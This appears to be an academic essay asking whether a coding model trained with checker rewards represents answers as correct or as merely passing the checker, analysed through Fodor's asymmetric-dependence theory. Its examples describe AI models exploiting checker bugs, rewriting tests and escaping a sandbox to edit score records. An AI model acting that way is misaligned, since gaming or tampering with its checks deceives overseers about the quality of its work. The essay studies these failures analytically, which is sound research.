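# "Passes the checker" and "is correct": whether counterfactuals can separate two contents that coincide in training

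## Rewards from a checker and the two candidate contents

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program (a "checker" or "verifier") accepts or rejects it, and training makes accepted answers more likely. After much of this training, a model may develop an internal state that correlates with answers worth submitting. That state might represent an answer as correct, or only as one that will pass the checker. As long as the checker makes no mistakes, both descriptions fit the same answers, so the rewards give no basis for choosing between them. The descriptions differ in cases that training never contained, such as a wrong answer that passes because of a bug in the checker.

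Since the 1980s, philosophers of mind have worked on the similar question of what makes a thought about one thing rather than another when both fit the occasions on which the thought occurs. Several of their theories use counterfactuals to answer it, which are claims about what would happen if things were different in some stated way. The same approach might show what a checker-trained model represents, but it is not obvious that it works.

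### How a checker trains a model

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, credit RLVR with the recent progress of reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLVR as a simple cycle that samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model's parameters to favour the correct ones, and repeats with the same questions, in some cases hundreds or thousands of times.

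In Lambert's coding example, the task is to write a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The checker runs the function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and compares the results with 0, 1 and 55. If all three match, the reward is 1, and under the usual scoring a single mismatch makes it 0. A function with those three values hard-coded, which returned nonsense for every other input, would earn the same reward as a working one.

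DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the details of one widely known version of the adjusting step. The model produces sixteen answers to a question, and the training algorithm scores each answer against the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the answer's own reward and A is its "advantage". Suppose rewards are 1 or 0 and the checker accepts four of the sixteen answers. The mean is 0.25, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each rejected one gets about −0.6. The algorithm then shifts the parameters to make answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. The formula uses only r from the checker, so A does not depend on why an answer earned its reward or how the model arrived at it.

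Descriptions of RLVR tend to use "accepted" and "correct" interchangeably. *Tulu 3* (2024), in which Nathan Lambert and colleagues named the method, defines the reward as a fixed amount "if correct" and zero otherwise. In practice, a deterministic function assigns the reward. On grade-school mathematics problems, for example, it extracts the last number from the answer and compares it with a stored one. Lambert recalls that the method was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". He explains that this name would have been slightly inaccurate because many coding tasks have any number of right solutions and no single stored answer, so a checking function has to stand in for the ground truth.

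In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) write R(x, y) = 1 when the checker accepts answer y to question x, and c(x, y) = 1 when y is correct. Training maximises the average of R over questions and sampled answers, and this objective does not include c. An answer with R = 1 and c = 0 is an accepted error. They prove that the full record of a training run, including every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, has the same probability distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are accepted errors. No monitor that reads only this record can therefore distinguish the two cases. As a remedy, they propose an audit in which someone independently determines whether a sampled answer that the checker accepted is correct.

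Their theorem concerns what an observer can learn about the answers. An observer could know that every accepted answer was correct and still not know what the model's internal states represent.

### Content, error and descriptions that fit the same cases

The content of a mental state is what the state represents. The thought that blossoms are forming, for example, has a different content from the thought that the sun is shining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes the question of why such thoughts have any content at all from the question of why they have one content rather than another. Content matters because it determines the conditions under which a state is accurate. Whether a belief about today's weather is true depends partly on the weather and partly on whether the belief is that today is sunny or that today is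 hot.

Most writers on mental content hold that a state with content must be capable of being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with smoke. In one sense of "means", smoke in a forest means fire only if there is a fire, so it cannot mean fire falsely. By contrast, the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. Thoughts are like the sentence in this respect. If a state inside a coding model represents answers as correct, it must be possible for that state to occur when the answer is wrong.

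Accuracy in the cases that have actually come up is not enough to identify a content. The standard illustration comes from Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. The extension of a general term is the class of all the things it is true of, and Quine suggests that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps have the same extension. The match is not exact in nature, since insects have hearts but no kidneys, but suppose for the sake of the illustration that every creature with the one organ has the other. The two terms would still plainly differ in meaning. One concerns an organ that pumps blood and the other an organ that filters it, and a list of all the creatures that satisfy each term, however complete, would not show which of the two a speaker had in mind. Terms that are true of exactly the same cases are coextensive. (Quine himself doubted that anyone had a clear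 standard for when two expressions are alike in meaning, a doubt that bears on whether there must always be a single right answer.)

In *Information and Content*, Cohen turns these points into conditions that a theory of content has to meet. The theory must allow for misrepresentation and distinguish between contents that always go together. If it is meant to explain how a physical system can have content in the first place, it must also do so without relying on notions such as meaning or belief. Each condition looks modest, but it is surprisingly hard to satisfy all of them at once.

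The best-known obstacle is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor put in its familiar form in 1984. On a crude causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan has a state that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. We would normally say that Joan mistook the fox for a cat. But because the fox caused the state, the crude theory implies that the state represents "cat or small fox" and that Joan was right. The same reasoning would rule out every other apparent mistake. A theory of content therefore needs a principled way to say which causes count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories reports that no proposal has won general agreement.

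### What would happen if

A counterfactual typically has the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example that if cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot. Saying that a wine glass is fragile is also, roughly, a counterfactual claim that it would break if someone dropped it, which can be true even if no one ever does. Despite the name, the "if" part need not be false. A claim about what a model would do without a length limit is a counterfactual in this sense even if someone later removes the limit.

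Counterfactuals appeal to theorists of content because they can separate things that happen to coincide. In Cohen's example, a thermometer reads 20 degrees, and both its own room and the room next door are at 20 degrees. The reading carries information only about its own room, because it would be lower if that room were colder, while a change in temperature next door would not affect it.

The thermometer is an easy case, though, because the two rooms are independent. A checker's verdict is tied to correctness because someone designed the checker to track it, and while the checker works, it would reject a wrong answer. Small changes to the facts therefore change both together. To separate them, one has to suppose a larger change, such as an answer of a kind the checker handles badly.

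Any such supposition assumes some background facts. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match is dry and the room has oxygen. According to the encyclopedia's entry, nobody has found an easy way to state which facts a counterfactual holds fixed. This is a practical difficulty for checkers, because the meaning of "if the model wrote a very long answer" depends on whether the training set-up would cut the answer short.

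### A coding model and its checker

Suppose a coding model has an internal state, S, that leads it to submit the answer it has drafted. A checker decides the reward, but it has a fault that makes it accept any answer longer than 10,000 characters, whether or not the code works. The fault never affects training, because the training set-up cuts every answer off at 4,000 characters. The set-up also makes the checker's files read-only, so that the model cannot rewrite the tests, and prevents the model from accessing the record of scores. Suppose also that the checker gives the right verdict on every answer that training allows. The developers lift all three limits when they deploy the model.

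The two main candidates for what S represents are the correctness content, "this output is correct", and the acceptance content, "this output passes the checker".

The example's length limit is ordinary. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a maximum of 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), later raised to 65,536, and *Tulu 3* reports a limit of 2,048 on most of its tasks, with a penalty for any response that did not finish within it. The stipulation that the checker never errs in training is less ordinary, although Arunkumar and colleagues describe checkers for mathematics and code as exact. Moya and colleagues point out that code can pass the available tests and still fail on inputs the tests leave out, as the memorised Fibonacci function would, and they are surely right about real test suites. The stipulation rules out an easy way to separate the two contents. If the checker made mistakes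 that the model could reach, some wrong answers would earn rewards, and one could argue that training had favoured the acceptance content over its rival.

Under this stipulation, R and c agree on every answer the set-up allows. Let J<sub>R</sub> be the average acceptance rate of the model's answers and J<sub>c</sub> their average correctness. J<sub>R</sub> and J<sub>c</sub> are then equal at every setting of the model's parameters, so they have the same slope everywhere, and a training algorithm that climbs one takes exactly the steps it would have taken on the other. Auditing answers from training would not separate the two either, because the auditor would find that the checker had been right about every answer.

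The model may still be more likely to learn one content than the other. It has already learned a great deal from text before RLVR, and it may find one way of sorting answers easier to pick up. The rewards would not correct that leaning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from simpler systems, in which developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. Seeking the coin and running to the right earned the same reward, and the agent learned to run to the right.

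Suppose that in deployment the model drafts a 12,000-character program that does not work, S occurs, the model submits the program, and the checker accepts it. If S has the correctness content, S was false and the model made a mistake. If S has the acceptance content, S was accurate and the fault lies in the checker. The program, the state and the verdict are the same on both descriptions. This is the disjunction problem again, with "correct" in place of "cat" and "correct or longer than 10,000 characters" in place of "cat or small fox". The analogy is imperfect because the acceptance content is about the checker itself, and a different checker would accept different answers.

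Cohen notes that a theory can use counterfactuals to rule out a merely accidental correlation, but not to distinguish properties that necessarily occur together, since no possible situation has one without the other. Unlike the properties in some of the cases that trouble philosophers, correctness and acceptance occur together only within the limits of training and separate in many other situations. It remains open whether facts about those other situations can determine what S already represented while the limits held.

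The example assumes that the model has such a state. A trained network might instead have only a large number of habits that together produce good code. Højmark and colleagues similarly note that a model may cheat by always adding a marker that skips the difficult tests, purely out of a narrow learned habit, without ever reasoning about rewards. They also give the assumption some support. They use "reward-seeking" for a model's tendency to represent its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards, and they note that training versions of several leading models reason explicitly, without special prompting, about what the grader rewards. This is evidence that some models represent graders, but it falls well short of showing that one identifiable state plays the part of S. If a model has no such state, there is no content to ask about, though we would still want to know what the model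 will do once it can write 12,000 characters.

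## Where the two contents come apart: bugs, tampering and escape

Suppose the coding model has the state S. While the limits on training hold, J<sub>R</sub> (the average acceptance rate) equals J<sub>c</sub> (the average correctness), and the match extends through the whole training run, including the final weights. The two contents diverge only outside those limits.

### Why the rewards cannot favour either content

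A policy is the probability that a model gives to each outcome on each task. Writing D(x) for the frequency of task x in training and π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) for the policy of a model with parameters θ, the difference between the two averages is

J<sub>R</sub>(θ) − J<sub>c</sub>(θ) = Σ D(x) π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) [R(x, y) − c(x, y)]

with the sum running over all tasks and outcomes. An outcome that the set-up allows adds nothing, because R and c agree on it. An outcome that the set-up blocks adds nothing either, because its probability is zero. The difference is therefore zero for every θ, and so is its gradient. The model may still attempt a 12,000-character program during training, but the checker then sees only the shortened version, which it judges correctly.

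Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so it helps to follow two runs step by step. Both start from the same parameters and use the same random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in a run. One run pays R and the other pays c. At the start they draw the same tasks and the same answers. R and c agree on those answers, so the advantages match and both runs change the parameters by the same amount. They then begin the next step from identical parameters, and the same reasoning applies until the end of training, when the two runs have identical weights. The choice of algorithm does not matter, provided that the runs differ only in which reward they pay. (Parallel hardware can add small rounding differences, but it would add them between two runs that both paid R.)

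A theory that derives content from the weights alone must therefore assign both models the same content, although one team of developers rewarded acceptance and the other rewarded correctness. Only a theory that also depends on other facts, such as how the rewards came about, could treat the models differently.

This is a stronger kind of agreement than having the same best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that leave various things derived from it unchanged. According to one of its theorems, an optimal policy that gives every optimal action some probability determines the reward function only up to changes that preserve optimality. Two reward functions related in this way can still assign different rewards to outcomes that training reaches, and so lead a model to the same optimum by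 different routes. R and c assign the same reward to every reachable outcome, so they also lead a model along the same route.

### Four properties that coincide in training

Once the developers lift the limits, "passes the checker" could mean three things. Under the original rule, an output passes if the checker's program as it stood when training began, faults included, would accept the actual output. Under the current checker, it passes if whatever program now does the checking accepts whatever input now reaches it. Under the recorded reward, it passes if the number in the record of scores is a passing one. In training, all three agree with one another and with correctness.

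The table gives one case for each way the two contents can diverge. It assumes the checker from the running example has one more fault, which is that it drops the last lines of any program between 5,000 and 10,000 characters long and rejects the program.

| Case | Correct | Passes the original rule | Passes the current checker | Reward on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working program, 3,000 characters | yes | yes | yes | yes |
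| Checker bug: broken program, 12,000 characters | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Checker bug: working program, 7,000 characters | yes | no | no | no |
| Tampering: broken program, 3,000 characters, after the model rewrites the tests | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sandbox escape: broken program, 3,000 characters, after the model edits the scores | no | no | no | yes |

A bug can make passing the original rule differ from being correct. Tampering can make passing the current checker differ from passing the original rule, and an escape to the record of scores can make the reward differ from the current checker's verdict. The proposal that a model represents only "what passes" could therefore mean at least three things: that it represents a draft as passing the original rule, as passing the current checker, or as earning reward. The rewards give no reason to prefer any of these. If S represents a draft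 as passing the original rule, S is false of the broken program in the tampering case. If S instead represents it as passing the current checker, S is true of that program but false in the escape case.

The checker accepts some broken programs and rejects a working one of 7,000 characters, so neither acceptance nor correctness includes the other. A theory that always picked the narrower candidate could therefore not choose between them. In practice, a model that tracks acceptance may hand over broken programs, and it may also withhold or pad working ones.

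Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, lists short, realistic faults of this sort. One mathematics checker accepts an answer if the first number in it is right, and one code checker accepts a program that prints the expected text instead of returning the value. Ray put these faults in deliberately, so the mathematics checker's acceptance of about 83% of wrong answers is little evidence about checkers in general use. Ray also ran 100 cases through an existing open-source checker, math-verify, which accepted all 40 right answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. All ten contained the right value in prose but lacked the final-answer format that Ray's stricter rule requires, so it is reasonable to doubt that they were wrong. Whether a checker has erred depends on what the task counts as an answer, so the correctness content needs a specification too.

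A stricter checker in the same test accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and rejected none of the 40 right ones. However, it could parse only 76 of the 100 cases, compared with 90 for math-verify. Ray warns that an overly strict checker can reject more valid answers.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguished fooling a reward function from changing it before RLVR reached its current popularity. Agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and many of the paper's examples are hypothetical. The paper separates the intended reward from the observed reward, which the agent receives from an implemented reward function that its own actions may alter. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the function's code or output, or interferes with the feedback that people use to update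 it. It tampers with the input if it gives the function misleading information, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The paper treats "gaming" an unaltered reward function as a separate problem, and the bug cases in the table are examples of it.

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters, each +1 or −1, set the value of a rock and of a diamond. The designers want only diamonds, but the agent can flip either parameter by stepping on a tile. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. The parameters wrongly favour rocks at the start, and visiting a user corrects them, so they also count it as tampering if the agent walks around the user to avoid the correction. In the table's terms, that case would be a bug, because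 the agent leaves the faulty original rule in place.

Their example closest to an escape comes from Super Mario. A fault in some versions lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. They put changes to a reward program's output in the same category as changes to its code. Questions about content require separating these two kinds of change, because a model can edit the scores while the checker's verdict remains "reject".

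Everitt and colleagues add that a description of an environment does not by itself determine what counts as tampering. Someone has to decide which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions its designers were relying on. Suppose the text of an answer makes the checker run a hidden command that rewrites the tests and returns "accept". This looks like a bug, because the original program accepts that text, but it also looks like tampering, because the tests have changed. Even the phrase "the original rule" needs some interpretation. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that a machine can break down, so its behaviour alone does not determine which rule it embodies. For most outputs, though, the table's distinctions are clear enough to use.

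### How far the agreement extends

Correctness and acceptance may agree on every answer that a run sampled, or on every outcome that it could have reached. A run learns only from its samples. If R and c agree on all of them, the run ends with the weights it would have had under c, even if another seed might have produced an answer on which they differ. Agreement on all reachable outcomes guarantees matching weights for every seed.

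"Reachable" is itself less definite than it sounds. A language model ordinarily gives every string of text some probability, however small, unless the sampling procedure discards unlikely continuations. Suppose an exploit has probability 10<sup>−9</sup> per sample and training draws 10<sup>7</sup> samples. If the probability stays constant, the chance that the exploit appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>10,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.01

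or about 1%. With 10<sup>9</sup> samples it would be about 63%. Some exploits are far easier to find than this. In Ray's experiments with faulty checkers, a random search through a fixed pool of answer templates found one within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics.

A single appearance of the exploit can have a large effect. Suppose it appears in a group of sixteen answers to a hard question and the other fifteen fail. Under the scoring formula in *DeepSeek-R1*, the run that rewards R gives the exploit an advantage of about 3.9. In the run that rewards c, all sixteen rewards are equal, so they provide no training signal. From that step on, the two runs have different weights despite their common seed.

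If training used exact gradients instead of samples, every possible exploit would contribute a little to each step. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show how small the contribution can be. In a simplified setting, each output's effect on the gradient is scaled by its own probability. Let Z be the set of outputs on which two reward functions differ, and let π<sub>0</sub>(Z) be its total probability before training. They prove that the two trained policies stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T if

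π<sub>0</sub>(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

Δ is the largest difference between the two rewards, and B is the length of the longest vector the model uses to describe an output. The distance between the two policies is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. If Δ and B are both 1 and ε is 0.01, the condition requires an initial probability below about 9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for T = 1 and below about 4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> for T = 2. The guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on, although policies that fail the condition may still stay close.

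The proof covers a single prompt and a simple kind of policy (a linear softmax, in which an output's score is a weighted sum of its features), so it does not carry over directly to a large language model, but it does support treating reachability as a matter of degree. The hard limits in the running example are a special case, because they give the long program a probability of exactly zero whatever the parameters are. A real sandbox probably falls in between, since its limits are software and may have holes. If an exploit was reachable only with probability 10<sup>−9</sup> and never appeared, it would be odd for that possibility to determine what S represents.

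Acceptance and correctness could also coincide well beyond training. Suppose a checker failed only on programs too long for any physical computer to store. The laws of nature would then rule out any case in which acceptance and correctness differ. This is a problem for an early theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, on which a signal's content is a piece of information that is not carried by any other information in the signal. As Cohen explains, if a law ties two properties together, each carries the other, so neither can be the content.

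In some tasks, being correct and satisfying the checker's rule coincide by mathematical necessity. Suppose the task is to name a prime number, and the checker accepts a whole number n greater than 1 exactly when n divides (n − 1)! + 1. By Wilson's theorem, the numbers that pass are exactly the primes. This necessity holds only between correctness and the original rule. Someone could still replace the program that does the division or edit the record of scores, so the other readings of "passes the checker" remain separable from correctness.

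### Properties that no possible case separates

Being prime and dividing (n − 1)! + 1 seem to be different properties, even though no number greater than 1 can have one without the other. Philosophers usually use a simpler example, in which a triangular figure has three angles and a trilateral figure has three sides. *Coextension and identity* notes that calling a figure triangular and calling it trilateral seem to be two different assertions. If the difference is real, something other than a case with one property and not the other must explain it. In 1982 the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed that causation explains it.

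Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, sets out Sober's case of a machine with two detectors in a row. The figure detector lets a piece of wire through only if it is a closed figure with straight sides. The angle detector then lets it through only if it has three angles. Every wire that leaves the machine is both triangular and trilateral. Sober argued that the wire came out because it was a closed straight-sided figure with three angles, not because it was one with three sides. If being triangular and being trilateral differ in what they cause, they are different properties.

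Marshall replies that the argument fails to separate what happens at different times. By the time the wire is in the angle detector, only its three angles matter, because its being closed has already had its effect. When the wire enters the machine, its closed, straight-sided shape and its three angles together cause it to come out. It does not follow that triangularity, the combination of the two, is a further single cause. A defender of Sober could say that it is, because the wire would not have come out without it. But by the same test trilaterality is also a cause, since a wire that was not a closed, straight-sided figure with three sides would have failed at one of the detectors.

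Clarke (2019), in *The Correlation Argument for Reductionism*, argues more generally that properties that necessarily occur together are really one property. The first premise is that a cause is whatever makes a difference to its effect, which implies that such properties have all the same causes and effects. The second is that no two properties have exactly the same causal powers. A defender of Sober would have to reject one of these premises, and both are widely held.

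Even if triangularity and trilaterality are the same property, thoughts about them might differ in content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) surveys reasons for thinking that belief distinguishes between claims that are true in all the same possible situations. For example, someone can know that all woodchucks are woodchucks without knowing that all woodchucks are whistle-pigs. Timothy Williamson objects that the intuitions behind many such distinctions come from unreliable rules of thumb. People readily accept that Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox but resist the reverse, even though "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms.

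It is hard to dispute Sober's point that the angle detector, taken alone, responds to angles and not to sides. A wire bent into an open figure with four straight pieces has three angles, so the angle detector would let it through. The figure detector would normally stop the wire first, but one could bypass it and test the angle detector separately. Similarly, one might find that a model recognises primes by searching for divisors if one tested the searching component on inputs the whole model never gives it. That would be evidence about how the model works, though Marshall's reply suggests caution about drawing conclusions about the whole from a component. This question does not have to be settled for ordinary checkers, because the broken program of 12,000 characters already separates correctness from acceptance.

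### Three kinds of counterfactual

Citing the 12,000-character program does not yet answer the question about S, because we can ask several questions about what would happen with it.

A counterfactual can be about the program itself. If the model submitted the program, it would be wrong and the original rule would accept it. This follows from the task's specification and the rule's definition, so nobody has to examine the model, and the answer would be the same if a person submitted the program. We only have to specify whether "accept" refers to the original checker or the one in place at the time, since someone might have replaced it by then.

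We can also ask whether, with the limit lifted, S would occur when the trained model had drafted this program, and whether the model would submit it. The answer depends on the weights and the circumstances, and can't be derived from a definition of correctness or acceptance. The equal-gradient argument shows only that a run rewarded for correctness would have produced the same model, with the same behavior. A different seed might have produced a model that notices the broken code and rewrites it.

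We can also ask whether training would have reinforced broken programs of 12,000 characters if the set-up had allowed that length. A run that used R as its reward would have reinforced such a program once the model produced one, while a run that used c would not. Yet with the limit in place, the two runs end with identical weights. A theory that relied on this counterfactual could therefore assign different contents to two internally identical models.

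The counterfactual about training also depends on what else one supposes. Developers who planned to allow longer programs might have tested the checker on some first and repaired it, in which case training would have reinforced only the programs that worked. The counterfactual also doesn't settle what the existing model would do, since that model might decline to submit the broken program even if training without the limit would have rewarded submitting it. Training without the limit would have produced a model with different weights, so anyone who appeals to it has to explain why rewards that were never given are relevant to what S represents in the existing model.

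## Asymmetric dependence: which causal link rests on the other

On Jerry Fodor's theory, the content of a state depends on what can cause it in the thinker as it now is, and on which of those causal links would survive if another failed. Fodor first published the theory in 1987 and stated it most fully in 1990, after arguing that natural selection could not settle whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. He revised it several times in response to objections. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, discusses three remaining challenges and concludes that the theory may be able to overcome them all. If the theory worked for the coding model, we could find the content of S by studying the trained model and its surroundings, without asking what rewards it would have received under different limits.

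### Fodor's conditions

As Cohen sets out the 1990 version, a state S has the property P as its content if:

1. It is a law that things with P cause S.
2. Things with P have actually caused S on some occasions.
3. If things with any other property Q actually cause S because they have Q, the link from Q to S depends asymmetrically on the link from P to S.

The link from Q to S depends asymmetrically on the link from P to S when two counterfactuals are true. If things with P did not cause S, things with Q would not cause it either. But if things with Q did not cause S, things with P still would.

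These laws hold only when other things are equal, so a dog that nobody notices in a dark room does not violate the law that dogs cause thoughts of dogs. The condition about actual causes excludes things the thinker has never met. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, imagines a substance on Pluto that no human could distinguish from water. It would cause thoughts of water if anyone came across it, but because it has never caused any, Fodor can deny that those thoughts are about it.

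Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists a fourth condition from Fodor's text, that things without P must also sometimes have caused S. Fodor wanted to account for what he called the robustness of meaning. Someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may think of a dog when none is in sight, and the thought is still about dogs. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, stress that explaining robustness is a different task from explaining error, and argue that Fodor's conditions are not enough for content.

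Fodor also requires the dependence to hold at a single time, not through history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories explains why with Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating does not mean food. Cohen gives a case in which history and present dependence run in opposite directions. A child learns to think about aardvarks entirely from pictures, so aardvarks could come to cause those thoughts only because pictures had caused them first. According to Fodor, once the child has the concept, pictures cause aardvark thoughts only because aardvarks would cause them.

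Fodor offers the conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary. If no property meets them, the state may still have content, but the theory does not determine whether it does.

### A fox mistaken for a dog

Suppose that dogs cause a certain state in someone, and that one evening a distant fox causes it too. Foxes cause the state only because they look like dogs, so if dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop as well. But if the person learned to recognise foxes by their tails, foxes would stop causing the state and dogs would still cause it. The link from foxes therefore depends asymmetrically on the link from dogs, which gives the state the content "dog" and makes the fox a mistake. The encyclopedia's entry also rules out the rival content "dog or fox", which the crude causal theory could not do, on the grounds that foxes or dogs cause the state only because dogs do.

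Whether the dependence is asymmetric depends on how we imagine each link failing. In *Covariance II*, a chapter of a 1989 book, the philosopher Robert Cummins makes this point about mice and shrews, but it applies equally to dogs and foxes. Both animals cause the state through a doglike appearance. If that appearance stopped causing the state, both links would fail. If only the foxes or only the dogs came to look different, only that animal's link would fail. To get an asymmetry, we have to break the dog link by imagining that the appearance loses its effect, and the fox link by imagining that foxes look different. Cummins admits he has no decisive objection to using a different rule for each link, but doubts that such a contrived pair of counterfactuals explains why anyone's thought is about dogs.

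Fodor proposed a rule that might help. The philosopher Ned Block had objected that the written word "cow" could have meant "tree", in which case trees would cause people to write it and cows would not. As Mariano reports, Fodor replied that the theory requires only a possible situation in which cows and nothing else cause the word, as long as it is closer to the actual situation than any in which other things cause the word and cows do not. In the fox case, the person need only learn about tails for dogs alone to cause the state. For foxes to cause it and dogs not to, the person would also have to lose a well-established response to dogs. That looks like a larger change, although Boghossian argues that the rule turns the theory into a version of the optimal-conditions theories that Fodor rejected.

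### When S forms before any check

If the coding model forms S by reading its own draft, and the checker runs only after the model submits that draft, the verdict comes too late to cause S. But even before the checker runs, the draft can be one that it would accept, just as a glass can be fragile before anyone drops it, so "passes the checker" could still be the content of S.

S came to respond to working programs because the checker accepted them. Had it rejected them, training would have weakened whatever led the model to submit such programs. Fodor rules out historical dependence, as in the case of Pavlov's bell, so this history does not show that the link from correctness to S rests on the link from acceptance. The same rule excludes the opposite argument, that acceptance came to matter only because the checker's designers built it to track correctness.

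One of Cummins's examples resembles this situation. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. A girl called Broomhilda learns to catch shrews, and would not recognise a mouse if she saw one. Cummins thinks that the state guiding her represents mice. Shrews cause it only because the tribe wants mice, but mice would cause it only because she practised on shrews, so Cummins sees no way to call either link more fundamental. Developers who want working programs but reward those the checker accepts are in much the same position as the tribe. But Broomhilda knows that mice work in the potion and shrews do not, so she already distinguishes the two in thought. We cannot assume that the model distinguishes working programs from accepted ones.

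If history does not count, we have to ask what would happen if each link failed now. The model presumably responds to signs in a draft, such as code that handles an empty list properly. Within the limits on training, drafts with these signs tend both to be correct and to pass. If the model stopped responding to the signs, correct drafts and passing drafts would no longer cause S. If the developers instead replaced the checker with one that enforced a different rule, the same drafts would still be correct and cause S, but would no longer pass. If they kept the checker and changed the specification of the task, the drafts would still pass and cause S, but would no longer be correct.

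Cummins's problem is therefore worse here than it was for the fox. To make acceptance depend asymmetrically on correctness, we break the link from correctness by changing the model's response to the signs, and we break the link from acceptance by replacing the checker. To get the opposite result, we break the link from acceptance by changing the model's response, and the link from correctness by changing the specification. Most people would agree on which pair of changes gives the right answer for dogs and foxes, but the dispute here is about which pair to choose.

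If we take "passes" to mean passing the original rule and "correct" to mean meeting the original specification, then only changes to the model could break either link. The case is then close to the encyclopedia's example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called "jade". If either mineral had stopped causing thoughts of jade, the other would have stopped too. Because this dependence runs both ways, neither mineral meets the third condition. Jade in general does not meet it either, because the link from jade would fail if the link from either mineral did.

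Correctness and acceptance are harder to separate than jadeite and nephrite. Each lump of jade was one mineral or the other, so someone with better instruments could have sorted the lumps. But every draft that training allowed was either both correct and acceptable or neither, so the correct drafts can't be sorted from the acceptable ones.

Philosophers disagree about what follows from a tie. Cummins takes the theory to imply that Broomhilda's state represents "shrew or mouse". Fodor accepted a similar result in a case from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, in which someone has learned the word "cat" only from robot cats and would apply it to real ones as well. Fodor said the word is true of both. If we treat S in the same way, it is accurate whenever a draft is either correct or acceptable, and wrong only about drafts that are neither. S would then be accurate of the broken 12,000-character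 program, which the checker accepts, and of the working 7,000-character program, which the checker rejects. This content is definite, but it is neither of the two we set out to choose between.

Fodor's rule about the nearest situation does not decide between correctness and acceptance. Most drafts that cause S are short working programs, which are both correct and acceptable. For wrong drafts to cause S while no correct ones did, S would have to stop responding to all of these programs. That is a large change, and a situation in which only correct drafts cause S is surely nearer, so correctness passes the test. Acceptance passes for the same reason, because drafts that fail the check could be the only causes of S only if S stopped responding to the same short programs. Fodor designed the rule for cows and trees, which do not overlap. Here the two properties share nearly all their cases, so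 both satisfy the rule, even though only one of them applies to the 12,000-character program.

One might reply that the tie is temporary, because correctness and acceptance are easy to separate once the limits are gone. Boghossian draws a distinction that supports this reply. Philosophers often imagine a liquid, XYZ, that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical structure. A chemist could tell it from water, so in some possible situations people call one "water" and not the other. The substance on Pluto is different, because it would show its distinctive properties only in gravity too strong for anyone to survive. Correctness and acceptance are like water and XYZ, since anyone who runs a long broken program can find that it passes the checker without working.

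Being able to tell two things apart does not determine which of them a thought was about, though. For water, Fodor also relied on speakers' disposition to use the word only for stuff of the same kind as their local samples. When they find that something is XYZ, they stop calling it water. A model might have a comparable disposition, so that S would cease once the model detected that a draft did not work, even if the draft would pass. That would favour correctness. Another model might keep S in that situation and lose it on detecting that a working draft would fail the check. Equal rewards do not guarantee either disposition, and if one of them settles what S is about, ranking the causal links adds little.

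### When the model reads the test results first

Now suppose the model can run the checker on a draft and read the result before S forms, and that nothing it reads in the draft itself affects S. A correct program makes the checker accept, acceptance produces a message, and the message causes S. Correct programs still cause S, but only through acceptance.

Fodor discussed the same structure in perception. A dog causes a pattern of stimulation on the retina, and the pattern causes a thought. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs can cause the thought only through one such pattern. If the pattern stopped causing the thought, dogs would stop causing it too. If dogs came to look different, they would stop causing the thought, but the pattern would still cause it. So the link from dogs depends asymmetrically on the link from the pattern, and the theory implies that the thought is about a retinal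 pattern. The dependence holds at a single time, so Fodor's exclusion of historical dependence does not prevent this result.

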